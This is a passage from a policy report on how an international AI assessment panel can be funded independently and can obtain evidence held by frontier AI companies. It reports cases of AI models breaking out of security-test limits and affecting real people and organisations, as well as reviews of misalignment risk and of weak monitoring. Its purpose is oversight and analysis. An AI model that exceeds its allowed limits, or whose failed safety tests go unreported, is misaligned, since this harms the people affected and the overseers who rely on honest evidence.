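4. Publish full declarations for all members and details of all funding, and set up a standing committee with rules on recusal and balanced writing teams.
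5. Pool or ring-fence donations, and separate the scientific work from the secretariat.

They assign the first three to the panel and the last two to member states and the UN Secretariat. This gives the panel too little responsibility for the fourth, since its members could publish their own declarations this month and the co-chairs could ask two outsiders to review them. Under the second proposal, members may speak less freely if they expect their doubts to appear in a public record. Summaries that leave out names would avoid most of that problem.

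The critics followed their own advice and declared their interests. Virginia Dignum disclosed that she had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the group disclosed that their laboratory has grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation. Their publisher, Tech Policy Press, added that it has received money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund also supports the panel. Dignum's service on the advisory body would more naturally incline her to defend the panel than to attack it, and readers can judge this because she disclosed it.

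On 25 September 2026, Ahmed reported in Byline Times, a British news outlet, that the panel had ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Four days earlier, the panel had published its first brief, on the security breach by agents that OpenAI was evaluating. A panel that wanted to protect OpenAI would be very unlikely to have chosen that subject, but the choice isn't evidence either way about whether the panel wanted to protect Anthropic.

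A tie to a company's funder is weaker than a tie to the company, and it does not by itself show that anyone changed a finding. How much it matters depends on the size of the funder's stake, whether the funder has a say in the company's decisions, how much of the member's income or budget comes from the funder, and whether the member worked on passages about that company. A declaration in the EMA's style would cover several of these points, and minutes that record recusals would cover the last. The word "conflicts" is too vague to be much of an admission, since it could mean that members had declared interests or that somebody should have stepped aside and didn't. The UN could clear this up by publishing what each member declared and what the panel did about it.

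## Paying for the work

An assessment body whose members have no conflicts of interest can still depend on one donor. If losing that donor would mean cancelling meetings or dismissing staff, the members have a reason not to annoy it, even if the donor never comments on a draft. How strong that reason is depends on what the money pays for and how easily the body could replace it.

### What costs money

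The IPCC and the UN Panel don't pay their experts, so most of their costs come from bringing those experts together, providing them with staff and publishing in several languages. The IPCC (2025) budgets 70,000 Swiss francs (CHF) for each day of a plenary, CHF 30,000 for each day of a bureau meeting and CHF 4,000 for each journey it pays for, plus 17% of travel costs for contingencies. At those rates, the 90 journeys planned for a single meeting of climate-science authors in 2025 came to about CHF 420,000. Technical editing in five languages added about CHF 610,000 to the 2026 budget.

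Staff costs are harder to estimate because other institutions often lend the staff. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists 21 people in its secretariat. Two handled fundraising and logistics, three from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and nine rapporteurs came from five other parts of the UN system. The list doesn't show who worked full-time or who paid them.

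Computing costs little if the body only reads research, but it becomes a significant expense if members want to rerun a published test on newer models.

Even when experts work for free, somebody pays for their time. IPCC authors volunteer hundreds of hours, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. Most members of the UN Panel had two or three meetings a week in the run-up to the first report, on top of reading and drafting. If each of the 40 members gives one day a week for 48 weeks a year, and each day costs an employer $800, employers contribute about $1.5 million a year. If the panel's four members from large American technology firms do this work in office hours, their companies are in effect making in-kind contributions that don't appear on any list of donors.

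Paying everyone would fix this, but $1.5 million is a lot for a small body. A cheaper option is to pay only members whose employers won't release them, and to publish who pays for everyone else's time.

### The IPCC's trust fund

The IPCC pays for its meetings from a trust fund that relies on voluntary contributions, mostly from governments. In 2025 the fund spent CHF 6.9 million and received CHF 3.8 million, according to preliminary figures from the IPCC (2026), so its cash fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million. Inside Climate News attributed the fund's decline in recent years partly to the loss of American money.

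The secretariat then worked out how long the money would last if gifts stayed at the 2025 level.

| Spending plan | Cost, 2026–2029 | What the IPCC would give up | Cash left at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As budgeted | CHF 32.9m | Nothing | None (the fund runs out by the end of 2028) |
| Significant cuts | CHF 26.2m | Many in-person author meetings, and translation of most full reports | CHF 3.7m |
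| Severe cuts | CHF 17.4m | All in-person meetings, editing, translation and printing | CHF 12.5m |

In 2027 alone, the severe cuts would reduce spending from CHF 9.8 million to CHF 3.1 million. About two-thirds of that year's budget therefore pays for things the IPCC could technically do without, such as in-person author meetings and translation. If a donor stopped paying, the IPCC could still produce a report, but fewer people would take part in writing it and fewer could read it.

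Governments' contributions also vary a great deal from year to year. The European Union gave CHF 3.1 million in 2023 and less than CHF 40,000 in 2024. Japan has been steadier, giving CHF 243,000 in almost every year from 2018 to 2024. By the end of June 2025, only ten of the IPCC's 195 member governments had paid anything into the fund that year. A year later, the IPCC had received 19% of its approved 2026 budget, according to the Pacific news service PINA.

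In March 2026 the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, told Inside Climate News that he had no "existential angst" about its funding. By December he was calling the situation "existential", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The fund still had money, but governments had spent nearly three years disagreeing about when the next reports should appear, and some opposed particular budgets because they favoured one timetable. An October meeting in Addis Ababa ended without a budget for 2027. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained that the secretariat may not spend the money it holds unless governments have agreed a budget.

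Governments agreed a partial IPCC budget for 2027 at an online meeting in early December. More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand that poor internet connections and unreliable electricity would make it hard for them to attend, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten managed to take part. Meeting online is an obvious way for a body short of money to save, but it can make it harder for the countries with the least influence to participate. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), Robert Vautard, the IPCC's co-chair for climate science, called the panel's upbeat press release "misleading" because the work would continue only "under very difficult conditions".

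A body with voluntary funding can therefore be left unable to pay for its work if donors stop giving or governments refuse to let it spend. Blocking spending lets a determined minority of governments delay a report without changing its text. Expert control over the wording, which the UN Panel has and the IPCC lacks, does not prevent this.

### Who can stop paying

| Source | Who can withdraw it | What follows |
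|---|---|---|
| Assessed UN contributions | The General Assembly, or a state that pays late | The UN spreads the shortfall over many programmes |
| Voluntary government gifts | One ministry, often without a vote | Meetings go first, and the remaining donors matter more |
| Philanthropy | A foundation's board or its founder | The same, sometimes because of a change of strategy unrelated to the work |
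| Company gifts | The company's management | The money goes, possibly just after an unwelcome finding |
| Compulsory levy on companies | The legislature that imposed it | Companies have to lobby for repeal, which takes time and attracts notice |
| In-kind support | Whoever controls the staff, building or account | The work that relied on it may stop the same day |

UN members must pay assessed contributions, which the General Assembly divides among them by a formula. This is the steadiest of the voluntary and public sources, but it still relies on large payers. The United States owes 22% of the UN's regular budget and China about 20%, and companies in these two countries develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models. Neither country can easily target a small panel by paying late, however, because late payment mostly harms the UN as a whole. The General Assembly gave the UN Panel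 no new assessed funding when it asked for secretariat support "within existing resources".

Voluntary gifts are quicker to arrange and let a government show its support. Donors can also earmark them for a specific purpose. Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States earmarked about CHF 900,000 for an IPCC support unit in Malaysia, which helped a developing country host part of the work. But earmarking can shape the panel's agenda. If a government will pay for a brief on cybersecurity and nobody offers to pay for one on jobs, the panel will probably write about cybersecurity.

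Foundations face the same temptation. The International Panel on Social Progress, a group of academics with a planned budget of €1.5 million to €2.5 million a year, seeks many funders so that it can work "without interference", according to its *Partnership and funding*. It also invites gifts for particular themes, which reduces that independence.

Foundations can give so much that the recipient can't do without them. In the first eight months of 2026, Bloomberg Philanthropies, an American foundation, gave $12.05 million, about a third of the $36.99 million that the UN's climate secretariat received for its supplementary activities, according to UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026). Germany and the Wellcome Trust, a British health foundation, together gave another third. If Bloomberg's board decided to stop giving, the fund would lose more money than if any one government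 withdrew.

Gifts from frontier companies are the worst way to fund a body that assesses frontier models. Even if a company attaches no conditions, it can decide not to give again next year, and every member knows this when the panel discusses that company's latest model. A panel that ignored the money would still have to defend each favourable sentence to outsiders who had seen the list of donors.

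A levy removes the company's choice. The sums would be trivial, since a charge of 0.001% on $1 trillion of combined revenue would raise $10 million. The UN has no power to tax companies, so a government or the EU would have to collect the levy and pass it on. The EU already charges very large online platforms for their own supervision under the Digital Services Act, its law on online content. In 2025 an EU court annulled fees charged to Meta and TikTok because the European Commission had set out its method in the wrong type of legal act. Companies will contest such charges, so the legislature should write the formula into the law. The assessment body should have no power over the rate, or companies could accuse it of raising alarms to increase its income.

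In-kind support can create more dependence than cash, even though it looks more modest. Suppose a company gives a panel free computing credits and access to its models, and the staff build their search of the scientific literature around them. The company can withdraw both by changing an account. The credits may also work only on the company's own machines, and they cost the company less than their list price suggests. Even friendly institutions withdraw such support. The World Meteorological Organization used to give the IPCC some administrative services for free, but the IPCC's 2026 budget included CHF 300,000 to pay for them. A body should accept in-kind help only if it could afford to buy a replacement, and it should publish the help's cash value.

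Pooling donations reduces the influence that donors gain by earmarking. Donors pay into one fund and the body spends it according to its own work plan, so no donor's money is tied to a particular chapter. Tucker and colleagues recommended this for the UN Panel. Pooling does not reduce the influence that comes from giving a large share, because a donor who supplies half of the fund can still halve it by leaving.

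### The UN Panel's donors

The last page of the preliminary report thanks four donors, none of them an AI company: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. It says the panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without their "financial and in-kind" contributions.

As Tucker and colleagues pointed out, the report gives no funding amounts, no split between cash and in-kind support, and no conditions. They also found it awkward that a panel worried about concentrated power relies on three high-income governments and a fund "rooted in technology-sector wealth". The panel's FAQ doesn't mention money, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds no funding details on its web page for the report.

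At least one of the four donors must have given a quarter or more of the total. Readers can't tell whether the largest donor was a government or the foundation, or whether it gave a quarter of the money or nearly all of it. The panel's only in-person meeting before the report took place in Madrid, so Spain's contribution may have included hosting it, but the panel hasn't confirmed this.

The General Assembly's resolution calls for voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency". This wording refers to the contributions and not just the donors, so the amounts should be published too, although a list of names arguably satisfies it. A short table would be enough, with one row per donor giving the amount, form, purpose, any conditions and end date of the support. The secretariat must already have this information from when the contributions were accepted.

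In June 2026, Yoshua Bengio asked the General Assembly to pay for more in-person meetings, saying it was "necessary to continue funding such initiatives, please", according to the UN transcript. Such meetings are worth paying for, but the person who may have to present unwelcome findings to governments should not also ask them for money. The secretariat has fundraising staff who could make the request instead.

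The panel may soon have to decide whether to accept a company's offer. The resolution encourages private-sector gifts, and Guterres (2026), in *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*, urged industry, along with governments and civil society, to "contribute to the Panel's work". That could mean evidence as well as money. It would be easier for the panel to adopt a rule against gifts from frontier companies now than to refuse the first gift from a company whose scientist is a panel member.

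### What sponsorship does to research

Medicine again has the best evidence. The Cochrane review of experts' conflicts of interest dealt with people who write recommendations. Another Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), looked at who paid for the underlying studies. It combined 75 papers comparing drug and medical-device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors.

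| Outcome in industry-sponsored studies, compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

Industry-sponsored studies were about a third more likely to reach a favourable conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often. The review's confidence interval for harms is too wide to tell whether sponsorship affected those findings.

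Lundh and colleagues found that the industry's studies did not differ from others in how researchers assigned patients to treatments or followed them up, and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who got which treatment. The bias may instead enter through choices that the usual checks miss, like comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one, or never publishing a disappointing trial. An AI company has similar choices when it decides which tests to run on a model and which scores to release.

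The review is limited evidence about assessment bodies. The association may not be causal, as with experts' conflicts of interest. The sponsors also had a direct interest in one product, whereas a company that donated to an AI panel would be paying for a survey of a whole field. Nobody has measured how much a donor's money changes such a survey. The review is still a good reason to label company-funded studies in an assessment, and a weaker reason to keep company money out of the assessor's own budget.

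### Two institutes that industry paid for

American tobacco companies set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1954, after experiments linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice. Their public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, helped design it. The council gave researchers nearly $300 million over four decades, and a board of respected scientists reviewed its ordinary grants. Much of the research was sound, but it often had little to do with whether smoking causes disease, and the industry cited it as proof that the question was still open. Company lawyers also chose "special projects" that bypassed the scientific board. One grantee, Freddy Homburger, found cancer in hamsters exposed to smoke and later said that the council had pressed him not to use the word "cancer" and had threatened his funding. The industry closed the council as part of its legal settlements with American states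 in 1998.

The Health Effects Institute began in 1980 as a response to a similar problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers distrusted each other's research on exhaust fumes, so they agreed to fund the institute jointly, with each side usually paying half. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor.

The institute's best-known test came in the late 1990s. Harvard researchers had found that people in cities with more fine-particle pollution died earlier, and industry groups attacked the study when the EPA used it to justify stricter limits. The institute hired outside analysts to reanalyze the original data. In 2000 they confirmed the main finding, which went against the interests of the companies that provided half of the institute's funding.

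| | Council for Tobacco Research | Health Effects Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Tobacco companies only | The regulator and vehicle makers |
| Who chose the studies | Scientists, except for projects picked by lawyers | A research committee independent of the sponsors |
| Who judged the results | No separate committee | A review committee that had no part in choosing the studies |
| What got published | Whatever helped, with pressure on some authors | All results, whether or not they suited a sponsor |

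Having good scientists on its board wasn't enough for the tobacco council, because its lawyers had a way around the board and no other funder could object. An AI body with excellent members could make the same mistake by letting a company pay for one special brief outside the normal work plan.

The vehicle industry's arrangement is less certain to work for AI. The EPA was going to regulate exhaust fumes anyway, so vehicle makers gained from having a referee that the regulator trusted. The UN Panel advises no regulator that could restrict a frontier company, so the company would have less reason to keep paying for unfavorable findings. The model would suit the EU or a national government better, with a levy replacing the half of the funding that industry pays voluntarily.

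### A $10 million budget with and without a cap

A panel with a budget of $10 million a year might spend $4 million on staff, $2.5 million on meetings and travel, $1.5 million on paid writers, $1 million on translation and publishing, and $1 million on computing and contingencies. If no donor may give more than 15% of the budget, or $1.5 million, the panel needs at least seven donors, because six could give only $9 million.

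Funding from seven donors can still be fragile if there is no cap on what each one gives. Suppose one gives $4 million and the other six give $1 million each. Under the cap, six would give $1.5 million each and the seventh would give $1 million. The table shows what happens when the largest donor leaves and isn't replaced. The reserve is one year's full spending, or $10 million.

| | Income left | Without a reserve | With a one-year reserve |
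|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $6 million | Spending falls by 40% at once | Full spending for two and a half years |
| 15% cap | $8.5 million | Spending falls by 15% at once | Full spending for more than six and a half years |

If the large donor left and there were no cap or reserve, the panel would lose as much money as it spends on all its meetings and paid writers. That would nearly end the work, and everyone would know this beforehand. With the cap, the panel would lose as much as it spends on its writers, which would hurt but would not stop a report.

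A panel that saved $500,000 a year would need 20 years to build a full year's reserve. It could instead save enough to cover its largest donor's gift for two years while it looks for a replacement. That would take $8 million without a cap, or $3 million with one, which the panel could save in six years.

Under the cap, the body must turn money away. If the UN's climate secretariat had applied a 15% limit to the $37 million it received, it would have had to refuse about $8.3 million from its three largest donors. A new body with four supporters can't meet such a limit. It could start with a cap of 40% and lower it to 15% over five years, as long as it publishes the schedule before the first large gift arrives.

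Donors can also get around a cap. Two foundations with the same founder should count as one donor, and so should a company and an investor that controls it. In-kind gifts should count at their cash value. Otherwise, a company could give $1.5 million in cash and another $3 million in computing credits. A cap also doesn't protect against several governments cutting their gifts in the same year, as they might in a recession or a diplomatic dispute. If three capped donors left together, the invented panel would lose up to $4.5 million, more than its single large donor gave in the uncapped version.

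A reserve helps only if the body is allowed to spend it. The IPCC began 2026 with enough cash for more than a year and a half of planned spending, but came close to suspending much of its work in December. An AI assessment body's founding rules should let the previous year's budget continue automatically whenever governments fail to agree on a new one.

The General Assembly's review in 2027 is the best opportunity to change how the UN Panel is funded. The Assembly could pay for a small secretariat and two in-person meetings a year from the regular budget, and use voluntary contributions for extra briefs, translation and travel. At the IPCC's rates, flying 40 members to two meetings would cost less than CHF 400,000.

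## Obtaining evidence that only companies hold

Even with secure funding, an assessment body can read a frontier company's test logs only if the company chooses to share them or is legally required to. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called this an information asymmetry between companies and society. The law requires some disclosures, but governments rely mostly on voluntary sharing for test data. Developers also decide how dangerous a model must be before they restrict it, and nobody outside the companies verifies those thresholds.

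Companies gained this position fairly recently. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry author grew more slowly, from about 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. The UN Panel's figure of 91% for 2025 covers "notable" models, a looser category than the largest ones, so it doesn't show that companies' share has fallen since 2021.

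A body that reviews published research faces a difficulty if most papers have no company author. The literature then looks fairly independent, but many of its authors have never examined the internals of the models they write about.

The panel also counted notable models by country. Institutions in the United States produced 59 in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. The US and Chinese governments could therefore compel companies to disclose most of the missing evidence. Other governments have to ask for it, unless they can threaten to close a large market to those companies, as the EU can.

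### Six kinds of evidence

The table lists evidence an assessment body might need. The last column shows what even a regulator might not get. A body without legal powers also needs the company's consent to get anything in the third column, unless the regulator passes it on.

| Evidence | Already public | What a regulator can demand | What usually needs consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Scores that companies publish with a new model | Evaluation results, in the EU | Full logs and abandoned tests |
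| Incident records | Company accounts, and databases at the OECD and MIT | Serious incidents, in the EU and California | Near misses |
| Usage data | Summaries that some companies release | Whatever the EU needs to check compliance | Breakdowns by country, age or task |
| Unreleased capabilities | Passages in some companies' risk reports | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, in California | Scores, and the models themselves |
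| Training details | A summary of the training data, in the EU | Technical documentation, in the EU | Methods that give a company its lead |
| Access to models | Commercial products and downloadable models | Access for an evaluation, in the EU | Versions without safeguards |

Usage data and access to models tend to come from different developers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine it directly, but its developer can't see what people do with their copies. The developer of a closed model can see nearly everything users do with it, but outsiders can examine the model only through the product. The UN Panel notes that companies have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy, so even the summaries they publish are hard to compare.

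Different tests also require different levels of access. A commercial account is enough to check whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice. To check whether a model is being honest, researchers may want to train a detector on its activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. The panel points out that outsiders can do this with a closed model only if its developer gives trusted evaluators deeper access.

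### Voluntary submission

The simplest way to get evidence from companies is to ask for it. The body publishes a list of questions and a deadline, companies send what they like, and the body records who sent what. This costs little and needs no lawyers, and companies sometimes volunteer information that hurts them. But the company chooses the evidence and usually writes the summary too.

Even a careful company can make mistakes in its own favour. METR, a California non-profit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' safety claims, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether its models could automate research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about this and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. It said it would probably have disagreed if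 it had had to rely on the report alone.

Omitting results can do much more damage than miscounting one answer. Suppose a model fails four of a company's 20 safety tests, and the company sends an assessment body only 12 results, all of them passes. The body sees a failure rate of 0%, when the true rate is 20%. This can happen without anyone lying. The company may have left out eight tests because they used an older version of the model, or because an engineer thought they were faulty, and people look harder for faults in a test when they dislike its result.

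If the company had picked the 12 results at random, the chance of missing all four failures would have been about 1.4%. But the body can't calculate this, because it doesn't know that there were 20 tests. If it treated the 12 results as a fair sample, it would conclude with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 22%, which is consistent with the actual rate of 20%. A larger submission would be more misleading. If the company ran 200 tests, of which 40 failed, and supplied only 120 passes, the same calculation would put the failure rate below 2.5%, when it is still 20%.

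The body's rules for submissions determine whether it can notice the gap.

| Rule | What the body receives | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Send the relevant results | 12 passes | The failure rate appears to be 0% |
| Also say how many tests you ran | 12 passes and the number 20 | The rate is between 0% and 40%, if the number is honest |
| Register each test before running it, then account for each | 12 passes and eight named gaps | The rate is between 0% and 40%, and the body knows which results to ask for |
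| Register each test, and let the body draw 12 at random | 12 results that the company didn't choose | The body has a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure |
| Register each test, and send every result | 16 passes and four failures | The rate is 20% |

Registration in advance is the least demanding rule that reliably exposes the gap, because the company commits to a list of tests before it knows the results. The rule has to cover repeated runs, or a company could repeat a failed test until the model passed. It also has to cover trial runs, or a company could use them to find out what to register. The list can stay secret so that nobody trains a model on the tests. The company can file a digital fingerprint of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed an entry, and show the list later.

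In medicine, a register of trials has shown how far published results can differ from the full record. The American drug regulator requires companies to submit all their trials of a new drug, including those they never publish. Erick Turner and colleagues used these files in 2008 to check the published research on 12 antidepressants. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to have positive results, but the regulator had judged only 51% of the full set to be positive.

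An AI assessment body has no power to make companies register their safety tests, but it could announce that from a certain date it will give no weight to results from tests that companies did not register in advance. Medical journals also lacked the power to compel registration. From 2005 the leading journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance, and entries in the main American register rose by 73% within months. The same approach would work for AI only if companies want the body to cite their results, which they probably do when the results are good.

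A register doesn't help if a company has lost track of its own records. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. It discovered the gap because of an outside request, which is a good reason for an assessment body to ask for whole sets of records even if it can read only a few of them.

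### When companies propose the yardstick

A company can also influence an assessment by proposing what to measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers track their progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree on limits and not cross them until they reached set milestones in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki saying that publishing OpenAI's own figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's curve and a list of objections.

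A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If those figures use natural logarithms, such a model would give the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 50%.

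An outside body would need to know that loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, with a total loss of 1,000 each, but one splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. Their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59, so a limit of 0.70 would stop the second model and let the first continue. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference if both companies use the same text.

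Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Kaplan argues that loss is also easy to game and that limiting it would push developers to do more reinforcement learning. Anthropic has an interest in the choice of measure, because a careless comparison would make its models look closer to the limit than OpenAI's.

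But evidence from open-weight models supports part of Kaplan's case. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that models with the same perplexity still improve over time, at about 52% of the speed of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading closed models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

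Both companies disclosed information they normally keep secret, and outsiders learned more from their disagreement than they would have from either curve alone. But they were discussing a measure on which they would later be judged. An assessment body should choose its own measures, or at least its own test text. It could write a set of new passages, keep them secret, and watch each company run its model on them. Neither company would have to release its model.

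### Confidential access under an agreement

Under a confidentiality agreement, outsiders read internal documents, interview staff or examine data, and the company checks their report before publication. METR has done more of this work than most. Between February and March 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents inside frontier companies in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR (2026), Anthropic also gave it an unredacted version of an earlier report on sabotage by Anthropic's models.

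METR's two later studies of Anthropic had very different terms.

| | Review published in October 2026 | Assessment published in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal version of Anthropic's August risk report | Internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff and AI use, plus about 15 interviews |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto publication or redact any part | Redact any non-public information |
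| What it did | Redacted nothing | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

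The withheld material therefore did not change the main conclusion, but it did change the reasons for it. An assessment body that had read only the public report could have given governments the correct conclusion with the wrong reason. The reason matters to governments because risk that is low thanks to good monitoring may stay low as models improve, but if it is low because of the models' limits, governments can no longer assume it is low once a better model arrives.

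The November assessment dealt with how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that, on clearly defined tasks, the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

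The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report also differed, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows. In the public version, the company said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and said that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. Neither statement is false, but the public one is more reassuring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR explained that it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

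Readers can't check the November result for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records Anthropic's statement that its redactions were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, and for a company that worries about an AI race it is also a safety concern. But it coincides with the company's commercial interest, and an outsider who hasn't seen the redacted material can't tell which motive mattered more.

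METR's agreement gave it the right to say publicly that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, a term worth copying in every such contract. Because of that right, readers of the November assessment at least know that something important is missing. Without it, a heavily redacted report can look complete.

A more basic objection is that the company can end the arrangement. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers that bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR is too small and too close to the company, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong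 social ties to employees of AI companies.

Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, but an assessment body doesn't need that power, since its job is to find out what is true. Revocable access is still a problem, because evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. A fixed contract of two or three years, with a public notice if the company ends it early, would reduce that pressure but not remove it.

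Cotra (2026), who took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, makes a different criticism of confidential work. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Publication also lets outsiders judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell a thorough investigator from a friendly one, and companies will prefer the friendly one.

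### Results from government testing institutes

Government institutes can often test models in ways that academics can't. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off. On 4 August 2026 the institute reported that the model had gone beyond the limits of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs.

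Because both numbers are public, anyone can calculate the rate, which was about 21%. An assessment body can use such a result with more confidence than a company's own, since the institute chose the tests and has no product to sell. The institute also houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, so the report's writers should be able to learn of new results early.

The institute agrees terms with a company, tests the model, and then publishes the results or passes them to the assessment body. Each of these steps can fail. The British institute has no legal right to a company's unreleased models, so it too depends on the company's consent. Security officials may keep the most worrying results secret. A government may also be reluctant to embarrass a company that it hopes will build a data centre in the country.

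Few countries have an institute that can do this work, and the UN Panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A body that relied on the institutes would therefore see AI mostly from the perspective of a handful of rich countries. It could reduce this problem by asking the institutes to run tests that other governments propose, for instance in languages that the companies have neglected.

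### Legal duties to disclose

The EU has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation on it, including evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. If the model carries systemic risk, the company must also report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand further information and evaluate the model itself, and can require access to the source code to do so. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

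The EU scientific panel can ask the Commission to use these powers on its behalf, but the panel must show that it needs the information for its work.

The Commission can use these powers to collect data only when it has a reason connected with its duties under the Act. The Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market, so it may not reach a model that a company uses only internally. Officials must protect what they receive. They may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements, but the Act doesn't provide for sharing it with an international scientific panel.

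California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which are one of the few legal sources of information about unreleased models. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires actual death, injury or catastrophe, so it doesn't cover an ordinary failed safety test.

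The California reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the emergency office must publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and leaves out the companies' names. The summary could show an assessment body how many incidents there were, but not which developer had the most. The law's rules on redactions are more helpful. A company that removes a trade secret from a published document must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, a ban that might cover some selective reporting.

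New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee it.

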